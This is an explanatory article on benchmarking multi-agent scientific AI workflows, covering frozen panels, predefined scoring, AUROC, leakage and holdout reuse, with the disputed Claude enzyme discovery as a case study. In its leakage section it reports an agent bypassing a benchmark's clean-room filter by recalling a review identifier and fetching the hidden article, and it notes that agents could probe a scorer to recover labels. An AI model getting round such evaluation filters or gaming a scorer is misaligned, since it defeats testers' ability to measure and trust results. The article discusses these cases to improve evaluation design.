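# How to Benchmark Multi-Agent Scientific Workflows: Frozen Panels, Predefined Scoring, Baselines and Null Controls

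## Coordinated AI agents in science, and what a claim that coordination helped must show

In a multi-agent scientific workflow, several AI agents divide a piece of research among themselves. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a literature search or a statistics program, reads the result, and acts on it. The workflow is coordinated if several agents or specialist tools pass intermediate results to one another before the system gives a final answer. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) lists drug candidates, protein designs, gene-editing experiments and hypotheses about biological mechanisms that multi-agent systems came up with and laboratory work then confirmed.

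It is much less clear how much of the credit belongs to coordination. The case for it starts from scientific evidence being scattered across different sources. *Cross-domain benchmarks reveal when coordinated AI agents improve scientific inference* (Wang and Buehler, 2026) gives the example of diseases carried by mosquitoes and ticks. Climate data can show that a region suits a mosquito without showing that the mosquito has settled there. Ecological surveys can find the mosquito in places where nobody has fallen ill, and medical reports often arrive after the danger has arisen. Giving each of these sources, or channels, its own agent and having the agents share findings seems a sensible division of labour. Wang and Buehler treat it as a hypothesis to test, since moving evidence between specialists may change the conclusion or only how people document it.

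### One run, from question to answer

ScienceClaw × Infinite, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in March 2026, is an example of a system in which AI agents coordinate without a central planner assigning tasks. *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) describes a population of agents that choose among more than 300 scientific tools. Each agent has a profile that sets its research interests and preferred tools, so a genomics agent and a chemistry agent will approach the same topic differently.

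Several agents could work together to find small molecules that might repair a damaged form of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. This question is an illustration, but the steps follow the sequence that Wang and colleagues lay out. A literature agent searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and stores the results as an artifact, an intermediate product that a later step can use and a reader can inspect. It also posts two requests, one for protein data and one for chemistry, to an index that all the agents can see. A protein agent scans the index, finds the request that matches its tools, stores the protein data and runs a sequence alignment to compare the protein with related ones. A chemistry agent answers the other request, works out how a chemist could make the candidate molecules, and stores a ranking of them.

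Each of the three agents has now stored an artifact, but none has seen all three. A program called the ArtifactReactor checks whether the artifacts fit the inputs of a common tool. If they do, it merges them, runs the tool and stores one new artifact that lists all three as parents. The agent whose reactor did the merging posts the result to Infinite, a platform where responses from people and other agents can set off further requests. When many requests are open at once, a formula gives higher priority to those that few agents have answered, that many agents share, or that have waited a long time.

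Every artifact has a unique address, a type, a list of its parent artifacts and a hash (a short string computed from the contents, which changes if anyone alters them). A reader can therefore trace a number in the final post back to the tool call that generated it.

Wang and colleagues write of the merged product: "This artifact could not exist without coordination." That is true of the file by construction, since it lists three agents' work as its parents. But the file cannot show whether one agent with the same tools would have arrived at the same molecules, and answering that question requires a benchmark.

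### The parts of a benchmark, and how to count an AUROC

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing methods under the same conditions. It is built around a frozen panel, a set of test cases with correct labels and matched controls that the testers fix before they score anything. With predefined scoring, they also declare the metrics, weights, thresholds and treatment of missing results in advance. They then run comparators, which are any alternatives to the coordinated workflow, on the same panel. A comparator might be a scripted rule with no agent, a simple tally of all the evidence, or a single agent with the same tools and information.

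To find out which parts of the workflow matter, testers can run an ablation, which means rerunning the workflow without one component. They can also use a null control, which means replacing a real ingredient with a meaningless one of the same form, such as randomly assigned labels. In a limitation statement, they say what the result does not show and where it may fail.

In many of these tests, a method must tell positive cases from controls, such as real planets from false alarms in telescope data. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen control, which can be found by counting the pairs in which it does.

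Suppose a method gives three real planets the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives three false alarms 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Three positives and three controls make nine pairs:

| | False alarm at 0.6 | False alarm at 0.3 | False alarm at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planet at 0.9** | right | right | right |
| **Planet at 0.7** | right | right | right |
| **Planet at 0.4** | wrong | right | right |

The method orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half a correct pair. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing averages 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all six by ten would not change it. A method can therefore have an excellent AUROC even if its scores are useless as probabilities. On a panel this small, each pair is worth 0.11, so a gap of that size between two systems can result from how they order one planet and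 one false alarm.

### From a gain to its cause

Suppose a coordinated workflow scores 0.89 on this panel and a baseline scores 0.67. These scores alone don't show that coordination caused the gain. The workflow may not really be better than the baseline, or it may not really be coordinated. Even if it is both, something other than coordination could have caused the gain.

The victory over the baseline may be luck. If a method ranks six candidates at random, the three planets are equally likely to land in any of twenty sets of positions. One set gives a perfect AUROC and another gives 8/9, so a random ranking scores about 0.89 or better one time in ten. With ten such methods, the chance that at least one scores this high is about two in three. A team that builds ten versions of a workflow and reports the best one raises its odds of a lucky result in much the same way, usually without meaning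 to.

In a system described as coordinated, people may have done the coordinating. A scientist who rewrites the question after a poor first attempt, discards weak outputs and sends the agents back to a promising one has supplied judgement that did not pass between agents. If the baseline received no such help, any gain over it may come from the scientist. The number of agents is also weak evidence of coordination, because hundreds can work in parallel without reading one another's output.

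Even if both premises hold, a coordinated workflow usually differs from its baseline in several other ways, any of which could have produced the gain. One difference is spending. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, could use up to $10,000 of computing per target in earlier protein-design work, far more than most protein designers can afford. Another is the information each uses. A workflow that uses four kinds of astronomical evidence should beat a rule that uses only one. In Wang and Buehler's planet-vetting task it did, but a simple tally of the same four kinds nearly tied with it.

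Tools alone can account for all of a gain in performance. In an article on agents in biology, Anthropic describes a team that asked several research agents, including Claude, GPT and the open-source Biomni, to fetch sequence data from the NCBI Virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team added gget virus, a deterministic retrieval tool. If the team had added a second agent at the same time, and compared the pair with a single agent that lacked the tool, they might well have credited the second agent with the gain.

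The baseline should also use the same underlying model as the workflow. A baseline score copied from an earlier paper generally comes from an earlier model, and a workflow running on a newer model may beat that score regardless of what its agents pass to one another.

### The effect of coordination, defined

The way out is to define the effect as a difference between two systems that are alike in everything except the exchange between agents. Write $K$ for the kit: the model, the tools, the outside information, the budget and whatever help people give. Let $S(K,1)$ be the average score of a system with that kit whose agents pass results to one another, and $S(K,0)$ the average score with the same kit and no passing. The effect of coordination is then

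$$\Delta(K) = S(K,1) - S(K,0).$$

A comparison with a baseline that has some other kit, $K'$, measures a different quantity:

$$S(K,1) - S(K',0) = \Delta(K) + [\,S(K,0) - S(K',0)\,].$$

The bracketed term is the gain that the better kit would have produced without any exchange between agents. If the workflow scores 0.90, the baseline 0.70, and the workflow's kit without exchange 0.87, then the kit accounts for 0.17 of the 0.20 gain and coordination for 0.03. The effect of coordination can also be negative, since agents may pass on one another's mistakes or use resources on messages that they could have used for analysis.

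$\Delta$ depends on $K$. Exchange that lets agents on a weak model succeed may add nothing for a model that can consider the whole problem at once, so a result from one kit is poor evidence about another. The averages also matter, because two runs of the same system seldom give identical results.

This definition requires separating information that enters the system from outside from information the agents work out themselves. Both systems need access to the same databases and papers. Exchange occurs when one agent passes on what it has derived from those sources, and the comparator must work without it. For example, a chemistry agent learns something new when it reads a protein agent's table, but this counts as exchange rather than extra information if the table was derived from sources available to both systems.

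Testers can remove coordination in at least two ways. They can keep all the agents but isolate them, merging their answers at the end by a simple rule, or they can give the entire job to one agent. Isolation fits the definition of coordination more closely, because it changes only whether the agents pass results to each other. Using a single agent also puts all the work in one working memory, which may help (nothing gets lost in a handover) or hurt (the memory fills up). This comparison is looser, but it is useful to anyone deciding whether to build a team of agents, because they will want to know how one agent would have done.

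Some systems sit on the border of the definition, and it is better to decide about them before seeing their scores.

If eleven agents each answer a question alone and the majority answer wins, they are not coordinating, because no agent receives anything from another before it answers. This setup is a fairly good comparison for testing coordination, since it uses many agents and their computing without any exchange between them. If the agents see the first tally and can then revise their answers, they are coordinating, because an intermediate result has passed between them.

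A system in which one model plays several roles is harder to classify, and the answer depends on whether the roles run in separate sessions. A builder may instruct a model to think first as a geneticist, then as a chemist, then as a sceptical reviewer. If this all happens in one continuous session, each role can see everything the previous role wrote, and a tester can't remove the exchange between them without breaking the agent. That is a single agent with an elaborate prompt. If each role starts in a fresh session and receives only a stored table from the role before, the handover is real and a tester can remove it.

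A system that uses a fixed script to combine several agents' outputs may or may not be coordinated. If the script feeds the protein agent's table to the chemistry agent, the system is coordinated, even though no agent chose the route. If the script only collects three scores and adds them up, the specialists receive no information from one another. Wang and Buehler's definition includes this second arrangement, since it covers specialist agents, models or tools whose stored artifacts feed a later "scoring or synthesis" step. That is a defensible use of the word "workflow", but it leaves no exchange between agents to switch off. If the sum does well, the test should compare its formula with other formulas on the same inputs. This matters for their own results, because scripted functions computed the benchmark numbers from frozen artifacts, while the language models helped with searching, checking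 and writing up.

### Better answers, better records, new representations

So far "helped" has meant a higher score, but builders also make other claims for coordination. Wang and Buehler complain that evaluations often conflate three claims: that the workflow performs better, that its results are easier to interpret and trace, and that it represents the data in a new way. A system can do any one of these without the others, and evidence for one claim provides almost no support for another.

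To support a claim of better performance, testers must run the coordinated workflow and an equally equipped comparator on the same panel, under rules they declared beforehand. The gap between the two must exceed the noise floor, which is the difference that appears between two runs when nothing relevant has changed. The measure of performance can be AUROC, an earlier warning of an epidemic, or fewer false alarms at the same detection rate, as long as the testers named it in advance.

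Provenance is the traceable record of how a result was produced. The natural test is to have an outsider pick a number from the final answer and try to trace it back to the raw data. A stricter test would plant errors in some intermediate tables and check whether readers with the record find more of them, or find them faster, than readers with only the final report. Hashes and lists of parents are not enough by themselves. A hash can show that a table has not changed since an agent stored it, but the table may have been wrong from the start.

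A single agent can also store every intermediate product with an address and a hash. If a coordinated workflow beats a single agent that lacks such a log, the gain should be credited to logging rather than coordination. In Wang and Buehler's benchmark, the single-agent summary is defined as keeping no channel-by-channel record, so its worse provenance is a result of the design, not an experimental finding.

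A new representation lays out the data in a new way, in which different things turn out to be close together. Wang and Buehler's example maps drug molecules to musical harmonies. Such representations are hard to test because people will find patterns in any sufficiently rich picture. The evidence should therefore include a grouping that nobody used to build the map, such as the medical class of each drug, and a measure of how often neighbours on the map belong to the same group. The map should do better on this measure than random maps, and better than the standard chemical descriptions if its builders say it reveals something those descriptions miss. Even a map that passes these tests may not show that coordination helped, because if the mapping follows a fixed formula, a single agent or a script could apply it. Evidence that coordination helped would have to show that agents working without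 any exchange between them produced a worse map, or none.

### The 950 agents and the viral enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that roughly 950 Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which the company named ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial arrays that became the foundation of gene editing. Nobody yet knows what ART does for the virus.

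*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search, drawing on Anthropic's preprint. The agents received one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The campaign took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 227,000 tokens per session. The agents recovered around 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

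This workflow is coordinated, since a reviewer receives another agent's work and the results of one task can lead to the next. But the find came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report.

Within days, other scientists disputed the announcement. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story, reports that a University of Copenhagen researcher objected, saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) identifies him as the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre,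 whose group had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing. It also reports that Anthropic told the Times it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and gave its biology team no access to them.

Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) covered the story for CNN in October. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more plausible that the search relied on considerable earlier knowledge and human direction. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin similarly called such systems "really good at grunt work" if specialists direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors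 are senior molecular biologists.

Anthropic's documents differ somewhat on how much humans guided the project. The announcement limits the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The preprint, as Bot Mutiny reports, divides the project into a search that ran "without human intervention" and a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The agent noticed the repeats during the search, so the later direction cannot explain how it noticed them. That direction may explain a fair amount of how an odd stretch of DNA became a described enzyme system, and if people chose which of the 19 reports to pursue, they contributed there too.

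The newspaper dispute was about priority and autonomy, which are separate questions from coordination. If Mestre's team saw the repeats first, the finding was less new than Anthropic supposed, but the agents' exchanges may still have been essential to making it. Even if no human intervened in the search, a single agent may have done all the important work.

Yoon and colleagues open the preprint by comparing Anthropic's agents with two older ways of mining DNA databases. Computational pipelines sort sequences by predefined features, so they miss oddities that nobody foresaw. Human experts notice oddities but cannot keep up with the volume. Anthropic also compares speed. In *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, written for China's Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) reports the company's claim that this kind of search, if it scales, could compress weeks or months of expert analysis into hours. These comparisons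 are reasonable for a claim about autonomy, but they cannot isolate the effect of coordination, because a conventional pipeline or a human curator differs from 949 sessions of a frontier model in nearly every way.

Yoon and colleagues, who built the system, offer the stronger-model explanation, which points away from coordination. They credit Claude's direct reading of the DNA, and they attribute that behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5, the model the agents ran on, that respond to repeated DNA.

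The number of attempts could account for much of the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that an isolated session has a 1 in 500 chance of landing on this stretch of DNA and noticing the repeats. The chance that at least one of 949 such sessions succeeds is $1-(499/500)^{949}$, or about 85%, without any agent reading another's work. Coordination may still have helped. The find came from a side path, and agents could open new tasks, so the agent that made it may have reached that DNA only because of what an earlier agent had found. The session transcripts could show whether it did, but neither they nor any other provenance record could show whether isolated agents would have found the repeats another way.

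A comparator for coordination would have to run the same search without any exchange between agents. It would use Mythos 5 with the same brief, database, tools and budget of 215.6 million tokens. A script would assign the enzyme clusters in fixed portions to isolated sessions. No session would have access to another's notes or take up a task that another had opened, and the tokens previously used for reviewers would go to more reading. In both versions, a rule that the testers had fixed beforehand would select the 19 reports, with no human choice.

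Both versions would need several runs, since a single discovery is a sample of one. ART could not be the target again, because Anthropic has published it and a literature search would now find it. It would be better for biologists to grade the reports from both versions for novelty and soundness, without knowing which version produced each report.

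## Frozen panels: fixing the test cases in advance

A fair test of coordination runs two well-matched systems on the same frozen panel, whose cases the testers choose before they know which system the choice would favour. The panel contains the labels, the matched controls, an identifier for every case and the written rule for including cases. It also records the date of the freeze and, for each case, the latest date from which a method may use evidence. To make later changes detectable, the testers store all this as a numbered public version or as a file whose hash they publish before the first run.

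The inclusion rule should be exact enough for a stranger to apply. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well agents combine clinical evidence, comes close. It reports the query used to find reviews in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, the date it was run (18 October 2026) and the number of records it returned (85). A list of cases is still necessary, because the query covers publication dates up to 21 October, three days after it was run, and could return more records if repeated a week later. The software also downloads the reviews' abstracts again for each run, so a publisher's correction could change a case without changing its identifier. Publishing a hash of each abstract as it stood at the freeze would reveal such a change without redistributing the text.

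"Held-out test set", a term people often use for something similar, means a set of cases that developers keep away from training and tuning. They may still alter it every month, while a frozen panel stays fixed and can be entirely public. A public benchmark, which anyone can run, may also change. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConBench, a benchmark of questions drawn from Cochrane reviews. It had 9,107 questions in January 2026 and 9,214 in October, and its monthly update also replaces reviews that have newer editions, so a score is hard to interpret without the snapshot date. Case studies, such as the discovery of the ART enzyme, differ from frozen panels because someone picks them for being instructive, often after seeing how they turned out, and they seldom come with controls.

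### What freezing prevents

The planet example from the previous section shows how little tampering it takes to improve a score. The AUROC was 0.89 because one planet, at 0.4, scored below one false alarm, at 0.6. It rises to 1 if the team drops that planet because its data look poor, or if the team keeps all six cases but relabels the false alarm as a planet.

Either decision could be honest, since data are sometimes poor and catalogues are sometimes wrong. The trouble is that the team checked only the case that hurt its score. On a frozen panel, the case stays in. If a label is wrong, the testers can issue a second version of the panel, explain the change, and score every method, including the baselines, on both versions.

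### Matched controls

A matched control is a negative case that resembles a positive one in ways that should not decide the answer. A control for a planet might match the star's brightness, the telescope and the length of the observation. If all the planets on a panel orbit bright stars and all the false alarms come from faint ones, a method can score well by measuring brightness alone.

Controls can also be too easy. When a planet crosses its star, the starlight dips slightly, and a pair of stars that eclipse each other can cause a similar dip. Such a pair is a hard control, while a quiet star with no dip at all is an easy one. Suppose two methods rank three planets against three eclipsing pairs, and the testers then add six quiet stars, which both methods rank below every planet:

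| Controls on the panel | Method A | Method B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three eclipsing pairs | 6/9 = 0.67 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Three eclipsing pairs and six quiet stars | 24/27 = 0.89 | 26/27 = 0.96 | 0.07 |

Neither method has changed, yet A now has the score that B had before. In general, if a share $e$ of the controls is so easy that every positive case outranks them, and $A$ is the AUROC on the remaining controls, the AUROC on the whole panel is

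$$(1-e)\,A + e.$$

Easy controls raise every method's score and multiply the gap between two methods by $1-e$, which can hide a real benefit of coordination.

Testers can match controls too closely. If they choose controls whose dips have exactly the same shape as a planet's, they remove the evidence that a good method should use. AUROC also compares each positive case with every control, including those matched to other cases, so testers who match cases one to one should also report how often a positive case outranks its own control.

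### Biased selection and circular labels

Freezing a panel preserves any bias in how its cases were chosen. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turned 1,000 AI papers into tasks that agents can run, and found that frontier agents surpassed the human researchers 74% of the time. The builders started with 124,816 papers. A language model screened these for quality and empirical methods, which left 21,354, and from those the builders favoured good papers that took little compute to reproduce. Building the median task took less than half an hour of GPU time. The 74% therefore applies to experiments that need little compute, some of which the builders had scaled down further, and is weak evidence about research that needs large training runs.

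A random sample represents only the pool it is drawn from. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) collected 300 scientific workflows, released 97 and kept 203 as a held-out set. It drew the 97 at random, but only from workflows whose official evaluation needs no GPU, while the held-out set includes some that need one. If a model did worse on the held-out tasks, it might have memorised the public ones, or the held-out tasks might be harder.

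Testers sometimes select cases for coverage. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which tests agents on simulated biobanks, uses 20 worlds that together include all four of its disease types and repeat every built-in bias several times. This is a sensible way to find out which problems make agents fail. But the average score does not estimate performance on diseases in general, because the mix of worlds does not reflect how often each problem occurs.

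Multi-agent benchmarks are prone to a particular selection bias, in which testers admit only cases with data in every channel because those are the easiest to run. Those are also the cases where combining channels can help most. Many real regions have climate data but no mosquito survey. The inclusion rule should state whether such regions qualify, and the testers should report how many cases it excluded.

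Labels can also cause trouble if they share a definition with one of the features. Suppose the testers label a region "at risk" when its summer temperature exceeds some threshold, and the climate agent reads that temperature. Any workflow with that agent will look excellent because the temperature determines the label. Real examples may be harder to spot. A catalogue might list a signal as a planet partly because the shape of its dip passed a check that an agent also runs. Labels are safer when they come from a measurement that no method on the panel can use. If the workflow reads only starlight dips, for instance, the labels could come from the slight wobble that an orbiting planet causes in its star.

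### Answers the model already knows or can look up

A model may have read the test answers during training (contamination), or an agent may find them during the test, for example on the web (a form of leakage). Jung and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of leakage. They used 268 Cochrane reviews published after the training cutoff of every model in their main comparison, and asked the systems to reach each review's conclusion from other evidence. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of an answer's facts that the review supports with the share of the review's facts that the answer covers.

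The systems first searched the open web, then worked in a "clean room", where a filter removed Cochrane pages, pages with the review's title and search results published after the review. Every system's F1 fell by between 0.020 and 0.172. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, dropped from 0.508 to 0.337. The ranking also changed, as Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro beat GPT-5.1 on the open web (0.392 to 0.344) but lost to it in the clean room (0.220 to 0.300).

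Leakage probably explains most of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, because the filter blocked every web page containing the word "cochrane", including some that would have been legitimate evidence. In a hand check of 150 tool outputs, 88% to 100% of the blocked outputs were correctly blocked, depending on the tool. Perplexity's systems also needed a different filter, so the change in ranking is less certain than the overall drop.

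Contamination and leakage can combine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had memorized the permanent identifier of one review, used the browsing tool to look it up in a medical database, and retrieved the article the filter was supposed to hide. Jung and colleagues closed the loophole but expect to keep revising the filter as agents find others.

Test cases newer than a model's training data can still have answers that appear in that data. Of the 65 items in *EvidenceAgentBench*, 18 come from reviews whose earlier versions reached the same conclusion, and 11 come from reviews whose conclusions changed. An agent that repeated the earlier conclusions would be right on 18 of these 29 items (62%) without reading any new trials. The benchmark labels the two groups, so testers can score the items with changed conclusions separately.

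Leakage can look like a benefit of coordination because it can help a team more than a lone agent. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of finding the answer to a case by searching. If eight agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. If they share their findings, one successful search gives the whole team the answer, and the team would beat a lone agent by a wide margin just by sharing what it looked up. Testers should apply the same filter to every method and report how many attempts it blocked.

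### Retrospective panels and forecasting

Most scientific panels are retrospective, meaning that the outcomes of their cases are already known. Testers might ask whether a workflow would have warned of a past dengue epidemic, and give it only documents from before the outbreak. Some hindsight will still remain. The model may have read about the epidemic in training, and the case counts for the preceding months may include corrections that health officials made later. The testers also chose the region because they knew it had had an epidemic.

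Matched panels can also make alarms look more reliable than they are, because they often have as many controls as positive cases, while real epidemics are rare. Suppose a workflow raises an alarm before 80% of epidemics and for 10% of controls. On a balanced panel, 89% of its alarms are correct. If an epidemic starts in one of every 200 regions it monitors each month, only about 4% of its alarms are correct. AUROC does not reflect this drop, because it does not depend on the ratio of positives to controls.

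To test forecasting, testers must freeze a list of unlabelled future cases, collect every method's predictions by a deadline, and wait for the outcomes. This is slow, and may take years for rare events. Using recently published answers is quicker but doesn't test forecasting. When a new Cochrane review appears, the trials it covers are already over, so an agent that reaches the same conclusion has summarised existing evidence rather than predicted a result.

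### How repeated use wears out a panel

A team can overfit a panel without seeing any of its labels. Suppose it submits yes-or-no answers for twelve cases and learns only how many are right. If it changes one answer and resubmits, the new total shows whether that change was correct. Repeating this for each case reveals every label within thirteen submissions. Few teams would do this deliberately, but a team that keeps prompt changes whenever they raise the score is extracting the same kind of information more slowly. An agent that can call the scoring program in a loop could recover the labels overnight.

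*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect on pure noise. The training and holdout sets each contained 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes per example and labels chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. The analyst then combined 500 of these into a classifier and tested it on the same holdout set. Its measured accuracy was above 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

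A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. A random attribute has about a 32% chance of passing the threshold on each set, and the directions agree half the time, so roughly $10{,}000 \times 0.32 \times 0.32 \times 0.5 \approx 500$ attributes survive by luck. Their average correlation with the holdout labels is about 0.015. Adding up 500 of them shifts the classifier's total towards the correct label by about 7.6, and the standard deviation of that total is $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. A shift of one third of a standard deviation puts 63% of cases on the correct side.

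If a team fixes its list of methods in advance, statisticians can correct for the number of attempts fairly easily. The correction is much harder when each attempt depends on the result of the last, as it usually does when people improve a workflow. Dwork and colleagues address this with Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its value on the training and holdout sets. If the two values are close, it returns only the training value. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout value with some noise added and subtracts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more values.

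The analyst can ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as few of them expose overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this limit and proposes a mechanism that returns only yes or no. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) also points to an algorithm by Blum and Hardt for competition leaderboards, which face the same problem.

These methods need far more data than most scientific panels have. The simpler of Dwork and colleagues' two bounds requires at least $\ln(6/0.05)/0.1^2 \approx 479$ cases to keep an average score within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence, and more if the budget is large. Wang and Buehler's benchmark includes panels of 12 and 16 pairs. With so few cases, the practical course is to develop the workflow on other cases, score the frozen panel once, and log any further runs. Splitting the evaluation into visible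 and hidden halves also helps if testers report the two scores separately. Lu and colleagues use such a split and let agents test freely on the visible half, but their leaderboard averages the two scores, so overfitting to the visible half can still raise a model's rank.

### Fixed and renewed panels

A fixed panel lets testers compare a new workflow with one from last year, but it becomes less useful as teams tune their systems to it and its answers end up in training data. The 268 reviews that Jung and colleagues used were too recent for the models in their main comparison to have trained on, but a model with training data from 2026 could have trained on all of them. Replacing the cases with new ones avoids this, but a higher score may then only mean that the new cases are easier.

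SciConBench now uses both kinds. It tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories on a fixed core set and on rolling panels, each containing the reviews published in one month. It finalises a panel only after that month has ended. It tests a newly released model on the core set and up to four recent panels, then on each new panel as it appears. It also runs three fixed controls, apparently reference systems that stay the same from month to month. These are different from the matched control cases described above.

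The reference systems help to show whether a score rose because the model is better or because that month's questions were easier. Suppose a new model beats a reference system by 0.10 on the core set but by only 0.02 on the newest panel. Chance or a change in the type of question could explain the gap, but it would be a good reason to suspect that the model has seen the core set. A fixed panel alone would not show this gap. However, rolling panels make comparisons more complicated. Two models released a year apart may share few or no rolling panels, so any direct comparison between them relies heavily on the core set, which is the part most exposed to ageing.

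Particle physicists can go further, because they can simulate data with any answer they choose. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one simulated dataset and up to seven and a half hours to write an analysis program, for example to measure the mass of the Higgs boson. The benchmark then freezes the program and runs it offline on "sealed worlds", simulated datasets with different hidden answers and detector behaviour. The Higgs task has 40 of them. Any frontier model will know that the real Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV, but in a sealed world the mass might be 115 GeV.

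Using many worlds matters as much as hiding the answers. In a simplified simulation, Novák and colleagues found that a program that always answered 125 outscored the expert analysis on a single world where 125 was correct. When the simulation used ten worlds, this program and six other kinds of flawed analysis each scored below the expert at least 96% of the time. On the real Higgs task, a program that reported a memorised value earned less than 1% of the expert's score.

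The testers run the expert analysis on the same worlds and report every score as a percentage of the expert's. A difficult set of worlds should lower both scores, so the percentages remain roughly comparable across sets. The benchmark therefore gets much of the benefit of renewing the panel.

The main limitation is that the method works only where people can simulate the truth convincingly. All the worlds come from the simulation of one experiment, CMS at CERN, and nobody can rerun the history of dengue with a different outcome. To prevent cheating, Novák and colleagues also withhold the sealed worlds and the code that builds them, so outsiders cannot inspect either. The team could publish a hash of the hidden answers before testing and reveal the answers once it retires those worlds, which would prove that nobody had changed them. The hashed file would need to include a long random string.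 Otherwise, people could try plausible masses until one produced the right hash.

Keeping the answers secret does not remove the problem of reuse either. Novák and colleagues say the hidden answers are redrawn for every evaluation, but they also offer to score new programs on the paper's existing sealed worlds. A group that submitted one revision after another would gradually fit its program to those worlds, much as Dwork and colleagues' analyst fitted a classifier to noise. Drawing new worlds for each request would prevent this, but it would require more simulation and another run of the expert analysis.

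## Predefined scoring: declaring the rules before seeing the results

A frozen panel fixes the cases, but testers can still change the outcome by choosing how to score them. A declaration made before anyone sees the scores prevents this, provided it covers every rule that could affect the result. Suppose a benchmark compares a coordinated workflow with a single agent at predicting outbreaks. The declaration might look like this (the values are invented):

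| What to declare | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary metric | AUROC over 40 outbreaks and 40 controls |
| Weights | 0.25 for each of four evidence channels |
| Thresholds | A score of 0.6 or more counts as an alarm |
| Exclusions | None after the freeze |
| Failed runs | One retry after a server error, then the worst possible rank |
| Number of runs | Five per method, all included in the average |
| Statistical test | A randomisation test that swaps the two methods' scores within cases |
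| Smallest difference that counts as a gain | 0.05 AUROC |

The last row is easy to leave out, but without it, a team that measures a gain of 0.01 can decide afterwards that the gain is worth having. The declaration should also list the model versions, prompts, tools and budget, since changing any of these can change the scores.

### Three metrics, three winners

Suppose three methods rank four regions that had outbreaks (O1 to O4) and four controls (C1 to C4) from highest to lowest risk. C1 is the matched control for O1, C2 for O2, and so on.

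| Method | Ranking, highest risk first | AUROC | Outbreaks above their own control | Outbreaks above every control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated workflow | O1 C1 O2 C2 O3 C3 O4 C4 | 10/16 = 0.63 | **4** | 1 |
| Single agent | C1 O2 O3 O4 O1 C2 C3 C4 | **12/16 = 0.75** | 3 | 0 |
| Scripted rule | O1 O2 C3 C4 O3 C1 O4 C2 | 11/16 = 0.69 | 2 | **2** |

Each metric has a different winner, and there is a good reason to use each metric. AUROC uses every comparison between an outbreak and a control. Comparing each outbreak only with its own control removes differences between regions. A health agency that can act in only two places cares most about the top of the list. A team that picks its metric after seeing this table can therefore pick the winner and still give a good reason for its choice of metric.

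Declaring several primary metrics still leaves much of this freedom. For their task on diseases spread by mosquitoes and ticks, Wang and Buehler list five "primary readouts": AUROC, matched-pair accuracy, median lead time, detection rate and a permutation test. If these had disagreed, a reader could not have known which one was meant to take priority.

### Forking paths and preregistration

Choices made after seeing the scores can distort a result, even when the team is honest and runs only one analysis. A team might look at its scores, notice that two regions have poor data, exclude them, and report the only analysis it ran. With different scores, it might have kept those regions and excluded others. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this dependence of the analysis on the data the "garden of forking paths."

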